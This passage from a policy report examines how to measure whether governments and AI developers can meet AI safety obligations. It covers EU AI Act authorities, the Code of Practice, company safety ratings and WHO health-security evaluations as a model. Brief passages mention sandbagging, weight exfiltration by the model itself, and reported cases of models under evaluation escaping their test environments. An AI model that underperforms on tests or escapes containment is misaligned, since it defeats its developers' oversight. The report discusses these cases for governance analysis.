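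The indicators also cover the five parts of capacity unevenly. They cover legal powers thoroughly and information about incidents fairly well. For money, they record whether a budget or fund exists but not whether it is large enough. For skilled staff, the closest indicator is a question about AI training for civil servants. None of the 130 facts covers the number of evaluators, the computing available for tests, or whether government testers can get a version of a model with fewer safeguards.

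Another difficulty is that the assessors count what companies and universities do as part of a country's readiness. For red teaming (adversarial testing), the sources include companies' own reports on their models. A country can reach tier A if domestic institutions have published both red-team results and tests of a complete AI system. Its developers could apparently supply all of that evidence, even if the government employed no testers. This may describe the country as a whole fairly, but anyone offering help has to know whether the government or the developers lack the capacity.

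EU law also makes the results harder to interpret. The assessors credit France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations, which is legally correct because these apply directly in member states. But the AI Office in Brussels, rather than national officials, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so a "yes" for France on those duties is no evidence of French officials' skills.

### Europe's missing authorities

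The EU's member states offer a useful check on how much a published law reveals. Article 70 of the AI Act required each state to name, by 2 August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify them. These authorities leave general-purpose models to the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, so naming one is much easier than supervising frontier AI.

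Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a settled national contact point for five states, a provisional one for three and none for the other nineteen. By 17 June the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine states that had designated both kinds of authority, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had designated neither.

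The latest count dates from 9 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, found that sixteen of the 27 states had still not properly met the deadline. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority, and ten other governments had made only provisional decisions that needed formal approval. The four counts measure slightly different things, so they do not show a precise trend.

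Austria was not among the 24 countries, but if the assessors had included it and applied the same rule on EU law, it would have earned at least a B on the indicator for the division of responsibility for AI. A country reaches tier B on this indicator if the law sets out duties for at least three groups, such as providers of AI systems, the organisations that use them, and regulators. The AI Act does this. Its description of the regulator's duties would have counted in Austria's favour even though Austria had not named the regulator.

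A missing authority also doesn't prove that a state is unable to create one. Austria and Belgium are rich countries with large civil services. Estonia is an even clearer case. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission has pressed the country to set up its oversight framework quickly. Liisa Pakosta, the responsible minister, blamed the delay partly on the EU's changes to its AI legislation and said she would prefer central oversight by the EU. Estonia's neighbours Latvia and Lithuania faced the same changing law and had settled contact points by April. This suggests that Estonia's delay is at least partly a choice, which training its officials would not change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the states that are late, which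 seems a better response than training when a government can comply but hasn't.

A country can also designate an authority without giving it the staff it needs. Ireland was one of the first six states to designate its authorities. According to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*, the government chose fifteen existing bodies, including the central bank, the railway regulator and the Marine Survey Office. It made sense to use regulators that already knew their industries, but ship inspectors probably don't know how to examine an AI system. The government therefore planned a National AI Office whose functions would include giving the other bodies access to shared technical expertise. A ranking by number of designated authorities would put Ireland near the top even before that office existed.

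### Other ways of measuring readiness

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Once a government agrees to take part, a local team works with UNESCO to answer questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure. The result is a country report with recommendations.

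A local team can talk to officials and learn things that aren't published online. The government may also be more willing to act on the findings because it agreed to the assessment, but it has some influence over how the report describes it. The method covers AI ethics broadly, so a country could complete the assessment without finding out whether anyone in government can judge a dangerous-capability evaluation. UNESCO supports the assessment itself, but if the report recommends hiring specialists, someone still has to pay for them.

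The Government AI Readiness Index is a conventional ranking that the British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles from public data. It mainly measures how ready governments are to use AI for the public's benefit, which is useful to a ministry planning digital services but is different from the capacity to meet safety obligations. A low rank does not entitle a government to any help.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring governance. It has 17 indicators on government policy, five on the work of civil society organisations and 15 on the conditions that support them. It scores countries across five equally weighted dimensions and deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Like the 24-country assessment, it relies on publicly verifiable evidence wherever possible, and it does not claim to capture informal or undocumented work. Its overall score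 makes countries easy to compare, but strength in one dimension can offset weakness in another.

Rankings also attract suspicion because of who produced them. In July 2026, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai released a global AI governance index that ranked the United States first and China second (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). The ranking may be fair, but outsiders cannot check it from the ranks alone.

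Cai and Guan, who work at the same centre, are more useful on what to measure. They warn that without evidence of capability, comparing countries' governance can become a superficial comparison of policy texts. They propose five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulatory institutions. Their skills category includes technical staff in the public sector, which the 24-country assessment largely omits. Much of what else they propose measuring, such as data centres and private investment, reflects a country's ability to build and use AI. But they also argue that including developing countries means enabling them to evaluate models and regulate what their governments buy, and a helper could test whether a country can do either.

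### From a tier to an offer of help

The 24-country assessment is already good enough to guide some decisions about help. If 18 of the 24 countries lack well-established incident reporting, it makes sense to develop a common reporting form they can all adapt, without first deciding which country is worst. The World Internet Conference recommends shared reporting fields, low-cost evaluation tools in local languages, and regional training. These are proposals, and the report does not set up a fund or assign a provider to any country. The tiers can also help a provider choose which governments to contact first, as long as the provider does not assume that countries outside the sample need no help.

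Sending specialists to a particular country requires more information. The helper has to start by identifying an obligation and who owes it. An Austrian authority that checks ordinary AI products needs different staff than the AI Office does, and a developer has different needs from both. The helper should then show the government its results and let it correct them, in confidence if necessary. This would reveal the hidden testing team and give officials a chance to admit problems that no public document mentions.

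Somebody also has to test whether the staff can do the work. An assessor could give a regulator's team three evaluations of the same model, one deliberately weakened, and ask which result they would reject. This would take a day or two and show more about the team's ability than another strategy document would. Testing staff in person costs more than reading websites and requires the government's consent, but health agencies already send outside experts to examine countries' preparations for epidemics.

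If the team fails, the helper still has to find out why. A visiting specialist will not help much if the government refuses to pay its staff or has no access to a model.

The last step is to turn the gap into a request specific enough for a provider to act on. If Maravia has a B for safety research, the request might be for a biologist for three months, starting in March, to train two named members of its staff on a model they already have permission to test. A laboratory with one biologist to spare can respond to that request, but it couldn't tell from the grade alone what help Maravia needs.

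## Developers: who cannot comply, and who can help them

It is easier to say what a developer lacks than what a government lacks, because the EU has published a detailed account of what developers should do. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten voluntary commitments. Signing up to them does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

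### What the Code requires

The work starts before the model is finished. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. A signatory then has four weeks to settle its safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. In the framework, it defines its own tiers of risk, based on capabilities it can measure, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error.

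Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also search for other risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

The scenarios determine the tests. Testers have to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, for instance by retraining it to stop refusing. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on tests. Under the Code, suitable evaluators might have a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field or experience developing a widely used test. They need enough computing power to repeat their runs, and the Code treats at least 20 business days of evaluation as appropriate for most risks. Their methods must be "state of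 the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a firm that copies what a good competitor did last year may fall short.

If the risks are too high, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them, and how strong they must be depends partly on how the developer distributes the model.

The developer also has to stop outsiders, employees and the model itself from copying the weights. At a minimum, it must plan for an attack by a group of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. The listed measures include encryption, a register of every copy, background checks and a team that responds to signs of intrusion.

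Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The developer can go without them if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if it started looking early (the Code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

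After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Allowances for small firms, and help from the AI Office

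Small firms get lighter paperwork, but their tests and security have to meet the same standard as everyone else's. The allowances cover small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. These firms can give less detail in the report they send the AI Office on each model, and can have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluators, but the Code says only that the Office "may provide support or resources", so no firm is entitled to it. Article 62 of the AI Act adds standard templates, an information platform and priority access to supervised trials, but it doesn't provide specialists such as biologists.

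The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, describes the year before enforcement began as a grace period for working with the Office. Since August 2026 the maximum fine has been 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, 3 percent is €600,000, so the €15 million maximum applies, which is 25 times as high. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments made under a code, so a small firm that tries to comply is unlikely to pay anything close to €15 million, though its lawyers will still take the maximum into account.

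The Code makes it safer to admit some gaps than others. A firm can admit that it found no evaluator, because the Code lets it go without one after a failed search if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Any signatory can send its model report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the Office an interim report and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. But no similar rule protects a firm that admits its own biological tests are weak, so it still has a reason to keep quiet about the gap that may need help most.

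### A 60-person developer crosses the threshold

Suppose that Tarnwell, an invented company in Lisbon, trains a model and wants to release its weights for anyone to download. It has forty machine-learning engineers, two security specialists, two lawyers, and sixteen people in sales and administration. The model just passes 10^25 FLOP. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Then

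10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

and the final training run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise.

Tarnwell can start its framework from a template that METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has put into the public domain. The template is based mainly on the Code. The table shows how Tarnwell might do on each duty.

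| Duty | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Met in-house | A lawyer and an engineer can adapt the free template |
| Assign responsibility for risk | Met in-house | The Code accepts a simpler structure for small firms |
| Identify risks and write scenarios | Partly bought in | The staff understand cyberattacks but not weapons |
| Get the model to perform as well as it can | Met in-house | The engineers retrain models for a living |
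| Test for the four listed risks | Bought in | Nobody has the required background in weapons or manipulation |
| Protect the weights before release | Partly bought in | Two specialists cannot watch for intruders day and night |
| Arrange independent external evaluation | Bought in, if anyone is available | Tarnwell has to compete with richer developers for evaluators |
| Build safeguards that survive tampering | Unmet | Users can retrain the model once they have the weights |
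| Notice and report serious incidents | Reporting met, noticing unmet | Most copies run on other people's computers |

The Code contains no prices, but its time allowance allows a rough estimate of the cost of testing. Testing four risks for 20 business days each, with three evaluators per test, takes 240 evaluator-days. At an assumed $1,200 a day, that is $288,000, or about 2 percent of the training bill. Computing and the separate external evaluation could easily triple the figure, but it would still be small next to the cost of training, and Tarnwell's main difficulty is finding the evaluators.

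Two provisions of the Code could reduce Tarnwell's work, but it probably cannot use either. The first exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. Much larger companies make the best open models, but Tarnwell's model is better at chemistry than any of them, so the company cannot safely claim the exemption. The second reduces several duties for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model" and brings no new danger. To use a competitor's model as the reference, Tarnwell would need that model's weights and details of its design and safeguards, which the competitor is unlikely to hand over. Tarnwell's own older models cannot serve as the reference because the new one outscores them.

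Tarnwell can't meet the remaining duties by hiring people. Developers can make tampering harder, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, but they can't reliably prevent it. Tarnwell also can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Open release makes it easier for outside researchers to study the model. Tarnwell can watch public forums for signs of misuse, but it will miss a lot.

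Staged release, one of the safeguards listed in the Code, would help more. Tarnwell could run the model on its own servers for six months, watch what users do with it, and release the weights only if neither the tests nor the monitoring raises concerns. It would lose some customers who want to run the model themselves, but it is able to wait.

### How outsiders rate developers

Anyone looking for real companies in Tarnwell's position has to rely mostly on public ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Institute staff used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

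| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
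| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also scored highest, averaging 1.83 against 0.58 for the other four. Taking part counts directly towards only one of the 37 indicators, but the answers gave the graders evidence on others. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer. The institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice, and it does not grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely reveal it.

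Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, so it may be right about some indicators, but openness doesn't explain why it has no published safety framework. The lack of a published framework does not prove a breach of the Code. Signatories have to give the AI Office the whole framework, but they need to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a company could comply fully without publishing anything about its framework.

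The Index reveals more about the rich companies because they disclose more. It found that none of the nine had run human uplift trials on its current flagship model. These controlled experiments compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Companies of this size can pay for a trial or start external tests earlier, so lack of money doesn't convincingly explain these gaps.

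SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies on the narrower question of how well they manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, Anthropic came first with only 35 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 22, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 18. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored fairly low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. A company can therefore score low because it hasn't committed to the work, even if it is able to do it.

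METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies and describes what they have in common, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights, but does not grade them. The policies come from Magic, Cohere and Naver as well as the largest developers, so a company does not have to be one of the richest to write one, though having a policy does not show that a company can carry it out.

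Outsiders can also test the models directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The results varied widely, and models with downloadable weights did worst. A developer cannot improve such a result by publishing a better document. But a model may behave badly because its developer lacked skilled staff, spent too little on safety or accepted the risk in exchange for openness.

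None of these ratings reliably shows which developers are unable to comply. The AI Office is better placed to tell, because signatories have to describe in their model reports how they tested the model and what access and resources the testers had. If Tarnwell reported that two engineers had spent four days testing for biological risks, the Office would know roughly what the company lacked. A rating organisation could ask companies for the same facts and name those that refused.

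### When money is not enough

The companies at the top of the Index have also had trouble testing models safely. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems outside the environments meant to contain them. Evidence collection for the Index ended on 3 June, before these disclosures, so the grades do not reflect them.

These companies failed even though they are among the best funded in the industry and employ many of the people who designed the tests. Money may still have helped, since a poorer company might not have discovered or investigated the problem at all. But isolating a test takes different skills from building a model. Somebody has to check every network connection, and the checks have to improve as models get better at finding a way out. The most capable developers may have large capacity gaps, even though they know more than everyone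 else, because their models are harder to contain.

Security may be another example. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online commentary, points out that Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it, and presumes that the company couldn't meet the older version. That is a guess, and Anthropic may have had other reasons. If the guess is right, this is a clear case of a rich developer that could not do what it had promised.

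If Tarnwell asks its engineers to test whether the model can hack computers, it needs someone to check the test environment as well as the test. An outside evaluator can provide both, but Tarnwell should ask to see the isolation plan before signing the contract.

### Chinese developers and a framework they can reuse

The three Chinese companies in the Index did badly, partly because none had published a safety framework. The graders still saw signs of capacity. They noted that Alibaba Cloud has safety staff on both its model and security teams, and that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. Z.ai answered the survey and has some arrangements for responding to incidents. DeepSeek offered much less evidence of capacity.

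China's rules also shape what its companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a summary of those rules so that they would not expect Chinese companies to publish as American or European ones do. The graders concluded that these companies' ratings largely reflected government regulation, and criticised the companies for leaving safety strategy to the state. Criticising their lack of initiative is reasonable, but it is little evidence of whether Alibaba could test a model for biological risks if an obligation required it.

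A Chinese company that wants to write a framework has a local example to follow. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework that any developer can adapt. It covers the process from identifying risks to governing them, and distinguishes yellow lines, which give early warning, from red lines, which a developer must not cross. The laboratory also tested a range of models against these lines, so a developer can see how the framework works in practice.

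This is probably the easiest kind of help to accept. The company does not have to admit a gap to anyone, and it can use a document from a Chinese institution without appearing to follow the EU or the US. Tarnwell could borrow from it too. But a template is most useful to a company that already has testers. A company without them could adopt the Shanghai framework in a week, including a yellow line for biological weapons, and still not know whether its model had crossed that line.

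### Where a developer can get help

Other developers know most about the problem. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and risk management, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Tarnwell can read the reports for free. It will not automatically see the confidential information, which may be more useful, because the Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models and meet its safety conditions.

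Competition law also limits how far rivals can cooperate. Two developers can usually discuss how to test for biological risks without much legal danger. An agreement on prices is plainly illegal, and an agreement to delay their next models could attract an investigation even if its purpose was safety. The Index reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided other major developers do the same. Lawyers would want a government involved before the companies negotiated such an agreement. For ordinary technical help, the companies can agree in advance on which subjects to discuss, exclude sales staff and have a neutral body run the meetings.

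Confidentiality is often a bigger obstacle for a small company. Tarnwell's unreleased model is its most valuable asset, and a biologist from a larger rival would learn how good it is. Tarnwell could keep the model on its own machines and let the biologist work there. But the rival also has secrets to protect, because a good set of biological questions shows which knowledge is dangerous, and the questions stop being a useful test if they leak into training data. The rival could run the questions itself and return only the results, but then it would need access to Tarnwell's model.

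Paid evaluators avoid much of this because they don't sell competing models. They can sign a confidentiality agreement, bring their own tests and work for several developers. Public testing bodies can offer similar expertise without a fee, though they choose which models to examine and may prioritize the largest developers.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. One fee probably does not create dependence, but an evaluator that earns half its income from OpenAI will hesitate to displease OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have paid their external testers. A developer could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund that a third party uses to hire evaluators. An evaluator's next contract would then no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

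### Too few people to check the work

The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois assume that qualified outsiders exist. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Some of these outsiders test models, while auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. Auditors need less knowledge of biology than testers do, but more access to internal records and decisions.

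By a rough calculation, the industry might need about 42 external testers, assuming three people per team. Suppose the twelve developers in METR's comparison each release three models a year, and each model needs an external evaluation for four risks. That makes 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 evaluations a year. A team that spends 20 business days on each can do about 11 a year, so the developers would need 14 teams.

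The forty-two people aren't interchangeable. A virologist can't test a model for cyberattack risks, and some weapons work may need a security clearance. Companies also tend to release models around the same time, so evaluators may be overbooked in one month and idle in another. Developers can hire away the best evaluators with higher salaries. New evaluators need practice on real models, which only developers can give them.

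Conflicts of interest reduce the supply further. An evaluator that designs Tarnwell's biological tests in March and audits them in June would be checking its own work, so Tarnwell needs one organisation to help and another to audit. In a field with only a few capable organisations, a firm that advises several developers could soon have no developers left to audit independently.

The Code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is a sensible response to the shortage, but it weakens the incentive to train or hire more evaluators. A developer might advertise for 20 business days at a low fee, then report that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office could discourage this by asking what the developer offered and whom it contacted. It could also publish, without naming developers, how often they use the exception and for which risks. If eight out of ten could not find a biologist,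 for example, governments and universities would know to train more biologists for this work.

### Should anyone subsidise compliance?

Some people will object to helping companies like Tarnwell at all. Nobody has to build a frontier model. A company that cannot test its product is usually expected not to sell it, and a subsidy lets it stay in a business it should leave. More developers also means more models to supervise and more chances that one of those models is dangerous. Subsidies would also be unfair to careful companies that paid for their own biologists.

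This is largely correct about cash. On the figures above, testing adds about 2 percent to the cost of Tarnwell's training run, or perhaps 6 percent including computing and external evaluation. A company that can raise $14 million for chips can set aside another million for tests. If its investors refuse to fund the tests, it has a good reason not to train the model.

The objection is weaker when money cannot buy what the company needs. Tarnwell may be willing to pay for a biologist but find that the few qualified ones are under contract to larger developers until next year. Refusing to help won't necessarily stop the release either. A company under pressure from its investors may publish the weights after a poor test, and no regulator can then get them back. Leaving all safety expertise with a few large developers would also protect them from competition, regardless of how safe they are.

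Public money should therefore go mainly to training evaluators and building tests that all developers can use, while developers pay for their own evaluations. Help should also be conditional on the company keeping the weights private until the evaluators have finished.

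## Health: outside evaluation followed by a costed plan

Governments accepted a duty to prepare for epidemics long before any developer had to test a frontier model. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require each to be able to detect, report and respond to diseases that could cross borders, but some still can't. Over the past decade the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has developed a procedure for finding out what a country lacks and turning the findings into a list of things to fund.

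### From a self-report to a plan with prices

Article 54 of the Regulations obliges states to report regularly on their own capacities. They do this every year with a WHO questionnaire. Since 2021, it has used 35 indicators to cover 15 capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Officials rate their country from level 1, which *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* describes as limited or no capacity, to level 5, which means advanced or sustained capacity. Nearly every state complies, and 184 reported in 2021.

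The obvious weakness is that officials are assessing their own work. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, a committee reviewing the International Health Regulations recommended adding peer review and outside experts. WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation in February 2016. It is voluntary, and a government that wants one must request it, find the money and agree on a team. According to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*, 116 countries had completed one by the end of May 2022.

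Officials from several ministries start by scoring their country from 1 to 5 in 19 technical areas. WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, a regional information note, says they must finish this before the outside experts arrive. The experts then spend about a week in the country, question the officials about their scores and give their own scores. The published report lists priority actions for each area. WHO recommends repeating the evaluation every four or five years.

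The government then writes a National Action Plan for Health Security, which breaks the priority actions into activities and estimates the cost of each. A donor can then decide, to take an invented example, whether to pay $600,000 to train 40 laboratory technicians over two years.

### Nigeria from 2017 to 2026

A WHO team evaluated Nigeria in June 2017. The country's overall score was 39 percent, which put it in the "not ready" category, according to Nigeria Health Watch. Some of the most urgent recommendations concerned laws rather than equipment. WHO's *Joint External Evaluation of IHR Core Capacities* (2017) gave top priority to legislation at the federal, state and local levels, and described legislative approval for the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control (NCDC) as critical. No donor could supply that approval, but Nigeria passed an act establishing the centre in 2018.

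The NCDC led its own mid-term review in November 2019. Its *Country-led Midterm Joint External Evaluation of IHR Core Capacities* (2020) shows a rise in the overall score to 46 percent. Nigeria scored highest on detecting outbreaks, at 58 percent, and lowest on preventing them, at 41 percent. Outside experts returned in August 2023 and gave the country 54 percent. The officials' own scores that year were similar to the experts', according to the Global Health Network's *Nigeria demonstrates improvement in its second Joint External Evaluation*.

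A rise of 15 points in six years probably reflects some real improvement, because outsiders conducted both the first and last evaluations. But WHO replaced its scoring tool twice between them, so part of the rise may come from changes in the questions. The higher score also did not mean that Nigeria had its diseases under control. A month before the last evaluation, it was fighting a diphtheria outbreak with 579 confirmed cases, about 7 percent of them fatal.

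Nigeria's 2024–2028 plan on drug-resistant infections includes a surveillance objective that matches priorities from the 2023 evaluation, according to the GHS Index's *Nigeria*. This is modest evidence that officials used the evaluation's recommendations, since a plan can repeat a recommendation that nobody carries out.

Money from the Pandemic Fund, which donors created for this purpose, was slower to arrive. In 2023 the evaluators told Nigeria that its states needed dedicated budgets for health security. By April 2026, almost nine years after the first evaluation, the Fund had still not given Nigeria a grant of its own, though in February it had approved $40 million for a regional project in the Lake Chad basin, which includes part of Nigeria. The government and other donors also fund health security, so the plan did not depend on the Fund alone. But a country can cooperate with every step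 of the procedure and still wait a long time for money from one of its main funders.

### How far countries overrate themselves

Because many states completed both assessments in the same year, researchers can measure how much officials overrate their own countries. In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) matched indicators that measure the same thing in both assessments and compared 1,445 pairs of scores from 108 evaluations in 93 states. Each level counts as 20 points, so level 5 is 100.

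On average the self-scores were 13 points higher, or about two-thirds of a level. The gap shrank over time.

| Period | Evaluations compared | Average excess of the self-score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – January 2018 | 52 | 20 points |
| February 2018 – December 2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| January 2021 – June 2022 | 3 | Slightly larger, but based on very few cases |
| July 2022 – December 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

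In the last period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no statistically significant difference.

Some officials may have become more honest once they knew outsiders might check, but changes to the questionnaires explain the results at least as well. The original self-report did not use five levels, and later editions defined each level more carefully. When a question is vague, an official can count a laboratory that exists only on paper, while an outside evaluator counts only one that works. The study also had only 22 evaluations in the last period, so it could have missed moderate differences on individual indicators.

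The comparison may understate how much other states overrate themselves, because it includes only governments that invited an outside evaluation and had it in the same year as their self-report. Officials who have just heard an outside team's verdict, or expect it soon, have good reason to score themselves carefully. Bishowkarma and colleagues all work for WHO, which runs both assessments, though their finding that self-scores run high does not make the agency look good.

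Self-reports are still useful for deciding where to send evaluators. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between countries' self-reported scores and outside evaluators' scores on matched items. The two assessments disagreed most about countries in the middle of the scale, around levels 3 and 4, and agreed more about the weakest. Bishowkarma and colleagues see this agreement as confirmation that the weakest countries need support.

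Part of that agreement follows from arithmetic. If a country's two scores average 25 and neither can fall below 20, they can't be more than 10 points apart. The practical advice still holds, because officials usually gain from a good score and so are believable when they report a bad one. A helper can start working straight away with a country that reports a bad score, and send its scarce evaluators to the ones that claim to be doing fairly well.

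### Whether the scores predicted anything

Officials and outside evaluators can agree on a score that poorly predicts how well a country copes in an emergency. COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to compare countries' scores with how well they coped.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers published in 2019, with two COVID-19 outcomes. These were how quickly countries found their first case and their deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation with deaths was 0.37 for the evaluation and 0.31 for the index, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Countries rated as better prepared therefore tended to record somewhat more deaths rather than fewer. In a simple comparison, the evaluation scores account for about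 14 percent of the variation in death rates (0.37 squared). The two sets of scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.82.

*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* examined 96 countries and found that joint external evaluation scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but that countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier studies had found the same pattern. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of 2010–2016 in which a 10 percent higher self-reported score was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer outbreaks crossing borders. These associations don't prove that the capacities saved lives, since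 rich countries tend to have both better laboratories and healthier people.

Defenders of the scores argue that reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor measure of preparedness. Suppose two countries have the same population. In one, 1,000 people die of COVID-19 and good laboratories identify 900 of the deaths. In the other, 1,500 die and poor laboratories identify 600. The better-prepared country had fewer deaths but reported more. Rich countries also have more international travellers, so the virus reached them early, and older populations, so it killed more of the people it infected.

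The relationship between index scores and death rates also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the relationship had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). This is a good reason to distrust studies that stopped in mid-2020. But Goldschmidt's sample is small and includes only fairly rich countries, and many of their people had been vaccinated by July 2021, so the later figures partly reflect how well each country obtained and distributed vaccines.

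Critics think the scores leave out what mattered most, such as whether people trusted their government and whether ministers acted on advice. The Pandemic Fund concedes that its own measure of need omits public trust, misinformation and government cohesion because it found no consistent data on them.

The critics have the stronger argument when someone uses the scores to forecast how a government will handle an unfamiliar crisis. A country can score 4 for emergency response and still have a president who ignores the epidemiologists. But the evaluations are reasonably good at establishing whether a country has a laboratory, which a donor needs to know before deciding whether to pay for one. WHO also recommends simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, which come closer to testing whether people can use what they have.

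### Paying for the gaps

The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which began work in November 2022 at the request of the G20 group of large economies. The fund gives grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. By June 2026 it had awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects covering 128 countries, and donors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). The fund reports another $10.1 billion in spending alongside its grants, $4 billion of it from the countries' own budgets. The $10.1 billion includes contributions in kind, such as staff and buildings.

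Assessments affect funding decisions at several points. The Pandemic Fund's *First Call for Proposals Annex 3* included scoring questions on whether a country had completed an external evaluation, a self-report or an action plan. The call that opened in April 2026 goes further by offering up to $244 million to 15 countries, including Nigeria, that face high risks, are poorly prepared and have never had a grant of their own.

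To choose them, the Pandemic Fund scored countries from 1 to 10 on hazards (H), vulnerability (V) and capacity, with low scores meaning a worse situation. It combined the first two with a geometric mean:

combined score = √(H × V)

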